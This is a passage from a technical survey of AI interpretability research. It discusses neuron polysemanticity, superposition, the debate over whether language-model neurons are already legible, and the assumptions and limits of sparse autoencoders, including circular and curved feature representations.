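For x = 3 and y = 2, the product xy is ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)² = 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The neurons respond to the sum and the difference of x and y, so an analyst who varies x and y separately will find that every neuron depends on both. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the pressure to align features with neurons is also weak when two features seldom occur together, because a misaligned neuron then causes errors only on the rare inputs that contain both.

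### Early comparisons with random directions

Long before language models became the main subject, researchers tested whether individual units were easier to interpret than other directions in activation space. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared units in vision models with random directions and found no apparent difference. Four years later, David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the image regions that most activated each unit with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures and other concepts. When they rotated the activations at random, fewer of the resulting axes matched a label, although the rotated activations carried the same information.

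The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Szegedy's team looked at the images that most activated a direction and asked whether they had something in common. Almost any small set of similar images does, and a viewer can decide afterwards what it is. Bau's team fixed the list of concepts beforehand, which left less room to choose a concept that fit the images. Their result is therefore better evidence that the units in the networks they studied were special, at least for concepts on the list.

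Bolukbasi's study of BERT repeated Szegedy's finding in a language model, and also found that a coordinate's apparent meaning changed with the collection of text. But it examined coordinates of BERT's final layer output, not MLP neurons. No nonlinear function like max(0, z) acts on those coordinates individually, so there was less reason to expect them to be more interpretable than random directions. The effect of the dataset is a more general warning, because an analyst who relies on one dataset can misread any axis.

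Neurons can be better axes than random directions and still not be the best ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations. The components better reflected what the network does and made more sense to people. This is compatible with Bau's result, which compared neurons with random directions rather than principal components.

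### Polysemanticity, superposition and mixed selectivity

Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition are different concepts, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables that an experimenter has defined. It is polysemantic if the inputs it responds to seem unrelated to an analyst. Superposition is the hypothesis that these inputs seem unrelated because the network stores more features than it has units, as overlapping directions.

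For example, two units can represent three features if the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, multiply the activations by its direction, sum the products and replace a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so there is no error. If the first two are present together, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These identify the right features, but at half strength.

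Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, and it works better in large networks. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. Real features are often correlated, such as those for whiskers and cats.

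The rotated units "u" and "v" show mixed selectivity without superposition. They carry two variables in two units, and rotating the axes back recovers both. The network that multiplies x and y is similar. No rotation can separate variables in superposition, because a rotated basis has no more axes than the original. This is the main argument for learning a dictionary with more entries than the network has units.

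A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher does not know the concept it represents. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post imagines a researcher with little physics who examines a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher calls the direction polysemantic, though it tracks a single quantity. When a neuron responds to two things, it can therefore be hard to tell from examples whether the cause is superposition or a single concept the researcher hasn't recognised.

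### The claim that networks are already clean

By the early 2020s, most interpretability researchers had accepted superposition as the leading explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret, and had moved away from studying them. Early interpretability scores for neurons seemed to justify this. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%). In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

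In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier helped develop the case for superposition at OpenAI. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and returns to the original evidence from an image classifier called InceptionV1.

A neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The standard example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature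 from that combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture and poor tools. When he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, but they didn't contain more odd combinations of features, as they should have if networks combine unrelated features when they lack capacity. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

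The size experiment is useful because the two explanations predict different results. It is less conclusive about the original network, since the improved architecture could have removed superposition that the original had. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons, which seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. This finding, like the 99–100% figure, depends heavily on the judgement of someone who already favoured one answer.

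For language models, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The training history explains the combination without relying on how similar the phrases seem afterwards, so it is better evidence than a plausible story about the end result.

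The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, in which about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models a neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, a gate g and a second sum p, and its activation is

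h = SiLU(g) × p

where SiLU is a smooth function close to max(0, z). If g is well above zero, h takes the sign of p, so the same neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the network. But it also means that 90% of poles is not 90% of neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

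### Removing neurons and describing them

The following month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), a more technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the experts the model had selected and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

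This test shows that the neurons affect the model's output mostly when they are strongly active, above about the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. Researchers who describe only strong activations therefore still cover most of a neuron's effect. The test does not show that the strong activations are understandable, and an average over all text could hide larger losses on rare tasks.

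To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They then used these connections to group each neuron's firings into "modes", so the grouping did not depend entirely on whether the texts looked alike. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

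AI agents then described each neuron in ordinary language, and the team tested the descriptions. A judge model given only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. In another test, the team replaced a neuron's activity with values simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the activity. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

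The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because it checks the description against what the model does with the neuron. The 95% figure is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "Colorado" would score well even if the neuron fired just as strongly for Utah. None of these scores alone shows that neurons are the right axes, since a random direction might also have a good description. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for this reason.

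### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at the other end. An MLP neuron can affect the rest of a transformer in only one way, by adding

h × w

to the residual stream, where h is its activation and w is a vector that stays the same for every input. Two situations that have nothing in common can both call for the same addition.

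One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model has to name either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John. An analyst who looked only at those inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

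Shone and Dunlap interpret w with the J-lens, an Anthropic method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how small changes at one layer affect later ones, averaged over many positions in many texts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a common objection, that neurons in different layers are hard to compare because each layer uses its own coordinates.

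The 1% figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%. It counts contributions made at the same moment, so it would not include a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. The figure also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the lens's average contribute very noisy estimates, and developed a version that mostly discards them.

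Shone and Dunlap's last finding concerns facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which seems to support the view that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A distributed code can therefore still have parts that make sense individually. (Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tries out neurons in safety audits.)

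Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to store features in superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The stream has fewer dimensions than one MLP layer has neurons and has to carry information from all the layers, so it has more need of compression. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. That evidence depends on the method's assumptions about what a component is. Still, the distinction is helpful because it shows how a model can have legible neurons and also use superposition in its residual stream.

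### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges's removal test used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a version of it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
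|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These are all dense models, in which every neuron is available for every token. In each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for one token still rose.

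Both sides can use these figures. The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that activity is sparse, and suggests that scale makes it sparser. The rising count matters more to someone trying to explain a particular prediction, because 286,000 active neurons are too many for a person to read, even if each one is clear. But that many are needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer, like the 200 or so neurons for verb agreement in Arora's study.

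The team also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has a router, which selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is always active, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. The 7.8% of neurons they kept is therefore a share of the selected experts' neurons only. Counting the shared expert raises the figure to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

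The router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons seemed unusually selective, but only for the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens first. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on token identity, so the result may not carry over.

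None of this measures whether the neurons are legible, despite the post's title. A model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear function. The team plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

### What counts as one thing

Whoever runs that study will have to decide when two uses of a neuron count as the same job. If a neuron writes "John" for both the evangelist and the password cracker, an analyst could count one job (writing "John") or two, since the uses have little in common besides the word. Cammarata's essay mentions the similar problem of whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing.

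In a footnote, Cammarata lists other choices that change the percentage. One is how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Another is whether the tool uses the text after an activation as well as the text before it. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations occurred because the next word was "boat", but they seemed unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication and says that early reviewers felt lost without a number.

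The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the jump between them does not measure only progress in models or methods. The 1.7% were neurons whose short explanation captured more than half of the variance in their activation. The 90% were poles that an auditor judged to have one main job, possibly with offshoots. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if its weak activations were irregular. The tools and models also changed between the two measurements.

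Bolukbasi's experiment showed that people readily see a pattern along a random direction, and the looser standard gives auditors even more freedom to find one because they may count any related use as an offshoot. If auditors found one main job for random directions nearly as often as for neurons, the 90% would mostly reflect the auditors. A convincing test would mix neurons with random directions, hide which was which, and settle what counts as "related" before anyone saw the examples. Tigges's modes partly address this problem because they depend on connections inside the model, but someone still has to choose how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes.

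### From neurons to behaviour

Several researchers doubt that the new results change much, even if the neurons are as clean as Goodfire believes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises their reactions, which MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

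Hilton's percentage is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding, but the objection behind it is sound. Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain why a model deceived a user or wrote a particular proof, because the explanation lies in how the neurons act together. Even counting only pairs, 286,000 neurons have about 41 billion combinations. Cammarata concedes that the findings are not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

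Goodfire is also reporting on its own work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes Goodfire's talks with OpenAI over an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. The company therefore has a financial reason to present neurons as promising. But some of the evidence comes from outside Goodfire. Arora's team worked at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, and published before the essay. Shone and Dunlap did their work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

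Arora's team also partly answers the question about behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct two-step questions that required it to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, including the one from city to state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. The researchers knew in advance what the steps should be, because they were repeating a case study that others had done with learned features.

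## Sparse dictionaries and the shapes they assume

Learned features of this kind come from a dictionary that researchers fit to a model's activations. Because of superposition, the dictionary needs more entries than the network has units. Researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder. This method needs no labels, so they don't have to choose a variable in advance, but using it still means making assumptions about the form that features take.

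### From sparse coding to the autoencoder

Sparse coding comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996 and used it to explain the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex. It approximates each vector x as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries, x ≈ Dz. Each column of D is an entry (a direction in activation space), and z contains the entries' strengths, which are usually zero and never negative.

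The objective, which Lubana and colleagues rewrote in Bayesian terms, is the squared error plus λR(z), where R is usually the sum of the activations in z. The dictionary entries have a limited length because otherwise the method could double an entry's length, halve its activation and reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Classical sparse coding searches for the best z separately for each input, in many small steps. An SAE replaces the search with a single calculation. Its encoder and decoder are

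z = g(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

where W and b are learned weights, g is a simple nonlinear function, d is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder is fast enough to run on billions of tokens, but it can produce only the codes that one layer of weights and the function g allow.

In Bayesian terms, the sparsity penalty is equivalent to assuming that most concepts are absent from any given input, that weak activations are more likely than strong ones, and that concepts occur independently of each other. When several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, these assumptions determine which one the method returns.

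If the four coloured shapes are coded with only the units "a" and "b", the red circle is the point (1, 1). One dictionary has entries for red (1, 0), green (−1, 0), circle (0, 1) and square (0, −1). It rebuilds each stimulus perfectly from two entries at strength 1, so R is 2. Another has one entry for each stimulus, such as (0.71, 0.71) for the red circle, and rebuilds each perfectly from that entry at strength 1.41, so R is 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, and an analyst who read its entries would find "red circle" and "green square" but neither colour nor shape. Whittington and Dorrell's energy argument applied the same kind of penalty to this example with two neurons instead of four entries, and it favoured separate neurons for colour and shape.

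Changing the penalty does not settle every question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction-based method can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every red object in the data were a circle and every green one a square, a single line would account for all the activity without separating color from shape.

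### Where an entry can be active

The encoder adds assumptions that are easier to overlook than the sparsity penalty. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues, derives them from the function g, which the encoder applies to the scores v = Wᵀx + b. In common SAEs, g projects these scores onto a permitted set, replacing them with the nearest point in that set.

In a ReLU encoder, the permitted set contains every list without negative numbers, so the scores (3, 1, −2) become (3, 1, 0). A TopK encoder also limits the list to at most k non-zero numbers, so with k = 1 the same scores become (3, 0, 0). A JumpReLU encoder keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. It combines ReLU with a second projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, that switches each entry on or off.

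The permitted set determines an entry's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the entry is active. A ReLU entry is active wherever its weighted sum exceeds zero, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU entry's receptive field has the same shape, but the boundary is shifted. A TopK entry's weighted sum must also be among the k largest, so its receptive field is a group of wedges that widen from the origin.

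An entry can stand for one concept only if the concept fits a region of this kind. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles from the origin. It also assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same k for every input.

Three concepts at the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line are enough to violate the first assumption. A ReLU entry is active on only one side of a cut-off, so it cannot isolate the concept at 2. A TopK encoder without bias terms cannot isolate it either, because all three concepts lie at the same angle.

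Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data with known concepts. They scored each entry by F1, which combines the share of the entry's activations that fall on a concept with the share of the concept's points that activate the entry. A perfect score is 1. In the first experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, and at most about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both.

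In the second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK used the same number of entries for each cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other encoders used more entries for the higher-dimensional clusters.

### A dictionary built around distance

To show that better assumptions help, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE. Each dictionary entry has a prototype, a point in activation space rather than a direction. The encoder measures the squared distance from the input to each prototype, multiplies each squared distance by −λ (here a scaling factor), and projects the resulting list onto the set of non-negative lists that add up to 1.

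Suppose the prototypes are at 1, 2 and 3 on the line, and λ is 1. An input at 2 has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1, and the projection gives (0, 1, 0), so only the middle entry is active. An input at 2.2 gives (0, 0.8, 0.2), so two entries are active. The number of active entries can vary between inputs, and an entry's region can be a small patch surrounded by others.

SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. The team then trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. Some SpaDE entries matched these perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored lower. On the activations of DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most specific entries for all ten image classes, and perfect ones for a few, including the French horn and the petrol pump.

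SpaDE also has limitations. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into needlessly specific pieces, as it did with one of the clusters. Because its activations sum to 1, each reconstruction is a weighted average of dictionary entries, which suits categories better than concepts that add together. In the experiments, only one concept applied at a time, whereas a sentence can be French, sarcastic and about tax. The team also chose data that violated the other encoders' assumptions, so SpaDE's success on them is unsurprising. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting an SAE to its data rather than as the best SAE.

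The limits apply mainly to entries read one at a time. On the line, one ReLU entry active above 1.5 and another active below 2.5 together isolate the concept at 2. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that several ReLU entries can isolate a concept whenever no outside point lies within its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. For a concept surrounded by others, the best single entry had an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven entries to be active at once raised it to 0.887. An entry that looks polysemantic can therefore supply a boundary needed to isolate a concept.

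Combining entries does not make them match human labels. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, looking in each for an entry that picked out words beginning with a given letter. They found a close match in only 5% of cases. The entry for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the team suggests that such entries represent something like "this letter near the start".

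The encoder can affect the angles between entries. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that an encoder that shares its weights with the decoder and has no bias tends to push entries that are active together towards right angles. Encoders with more freedom leave more overlap. An analyst who interprets the angle between two entries as a relation between two concepts may therefore be partly measuring the SAE's design.

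### Weekdays on a circle

Describing a feature as a direction works well for something that varies only in degree, but days of the week form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They excluded two kinds of false positive. The first combines features that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might. The second combines features that are never active at the same time, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it in either of these ways.

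Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so no one entry can represent a circle. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, an SAE with one entry per day can represent each day with a total activation of 1. An SAE with four entries, one for each direction along the two axes, needs a total of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.4 for a day at 51 degrees. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate entries, and the order of the days shows up only in the angles between those entries.

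Engels and colleagues used this by grouping entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. GPT-2 has the circles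 too, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so the shape alone does not show that a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or go undetected by their method of grouping dictionary entries.

### A curve for counting characters

A model trained on text with a fixed line width has to predict where each line breaks, even though it receives tokens and can't see the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. A linear probe on an early layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters so far in the line. From this result, an analyst might have concluded that the model has a single direction for character count.

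The counts lie on a twisting curve. The team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. One dimension would leave neighbouring counts too hard to distinguish, while 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful. The dictionary represented the curve with ten entries, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, much as each place cell fires along one stretch of a track. Two or three neighbouring entries were enough to reconstruct any point on the curve fairly accurately.

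The curve also made the calculation easier to understand. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, and the two match when the end of the line is near. When the team replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the one for another count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly. The same process is a large network of small interactions when it is described in dictionary entries. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", but add that studying the curve directly took a lot of work and was possible because they knew which quantity to vary.

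### Features stored by size

Circles and curves stay within a small subspace of their own, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that does not. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The obvious solution is to give each position in the sequence its own subspace.

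The smallest networks instead stored each token at a different scale, much as the digits of 352 share one number line but stand for hundreds, tens and ones. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each position can be identified by peeling away the layers for earlier positions. The code is not linear, since any direction cuts across several layers. They tested this account by trying to change one remembered token without disturbing the others.

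| Units in the network | Changing a position's subspace | Changing a token at its position's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The percentages show how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly. In networks of 128 and 256 units, subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens scored 54% and 97%, better than subspaces for single tokens, but both kinds failed in the two smallest networks. The researchers found the onion only after noticing that the small networks let in less of each successive token. A small network on an artificial task is weak evidence about language models, but it refutes the strongest version of the linear hypothesis, that networks learn only directions. It also suggests that a network short of space is more likely to use another kind of representation.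 Both methods worked in the largest networks, so success with one description did not rule out the other.

### Captured, shattered or diluted

If language models contain many curves, a dictionary of directions may preserve them without making them visible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. For example, the weekday circle occupies about three dimensions if we include how strongly the model represents a day at all. An SAE captures the circle if the same three or so entries are active for every day and only their strengths change. It shatters the circle if each day has its own entry. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping entries each cover part of the circle and no small group covers all of it.

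The team first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured these shapes best when it could use about four entries per input. With fewer entries, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it diluted them.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. For known curves such as temperature, colour and age, they added entries one at a time and measured how much of the curve each set could rebuild. Reconstruction kept improving well after there were more entries than dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some entries were active for years with a particular final digit, while others covered a decade. Someone who read only one of these entries would have little reason to suspect a timeline.

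To reassemble the curves, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They recorded each entry i as on (sᵢ = +1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two entries. Entries that capture a shape together have positive links, and entries that shatter it have negative ones because they exclude each other. A strong link of either sign suggests that two entries belong together.

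In a comparison using three known curves, these links grouped the entries correctly, but similarity of direction, which Engels's team had relied on, did not. The comparison covered only nine entries, and similarity of direction had been enough to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colour and political leaning. It also found a curve nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The team still regards regrouping as a workaround, because entries that belong to several shapes make the links less clear.

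### The missing assumption about time

An SAE's penalty treats each token as independent of the tokens before it, although earlier tokens account for much of the current activation. Lubana and colleagues show that this can also cause splitting. If an activation varies in more directions than the number of entries the SAE can activate at once, even neighbouring points must have different sets of active entries.

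Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from the preceding tokens, and an ordinary SAE encodes the remainder. The sparsity penalty applies only to the remainder, so the method assumes independence across tokens only for what is new at each token, rather than for all concepts. The team admits that this narrower assumption is open to question.

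On Gemma-2-2B, the method rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard SAEs. Its two parts carried different information. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard SAEs. In stories with clear breaks between events, the predicted part stayed similar within an event and changed at the break. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word.

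The team also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predicted part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the standard SAEs' codes matched the misleading one. This fairly demonstrates that the activations contained the correct reading and that standard SAEs obscured it. The smoothness of the predicted part is less impressive, because anything computed from the preceding context tends to change slowly.

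### The same data, a different dictionary

If SAEs recovered a model's real features, two of them trained on the same activations should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' entries one to one to maximize the total similarity between matched entries, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

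In a small model, Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched entries were rarely active or hard to interpret, but some had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

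Agreement between SAEs fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with the traditional penalty than for newer TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had reported over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. A circle has no natural starting point, so three entries spaced around it would work equally well if all three were rotated by 20 degrees. Two SAEs could therefore learn completely different entries for the same circle. This could well explain part of the instability, but it seems less likely to explain it for an entry as specific as Supreme Court citations. Comparing groups of entries across seeds would test whether the groups match even when the individual entries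 don't.

### A test against ordinary probes

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, training probes. If SAE entries correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones.

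"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" compares linear probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) activations with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. It uses 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, the SAE probe uses only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

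The comparison tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final score for a simulated practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also had no advantage over ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison with up to half the labels wrong.

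Sparse dictionaries did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One entry identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUROC of 0.99), but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. An automated method would probably have labeled it an entry for living rooms.

The study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. When SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. Once the ordinary probes could use every token too, that figure fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of a model's true features might improve probes only a little, so the result is stronger evidence that SAEs aren't useful for this task than that their entries aren't real features.

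### The case for SAEs as tools of discovery

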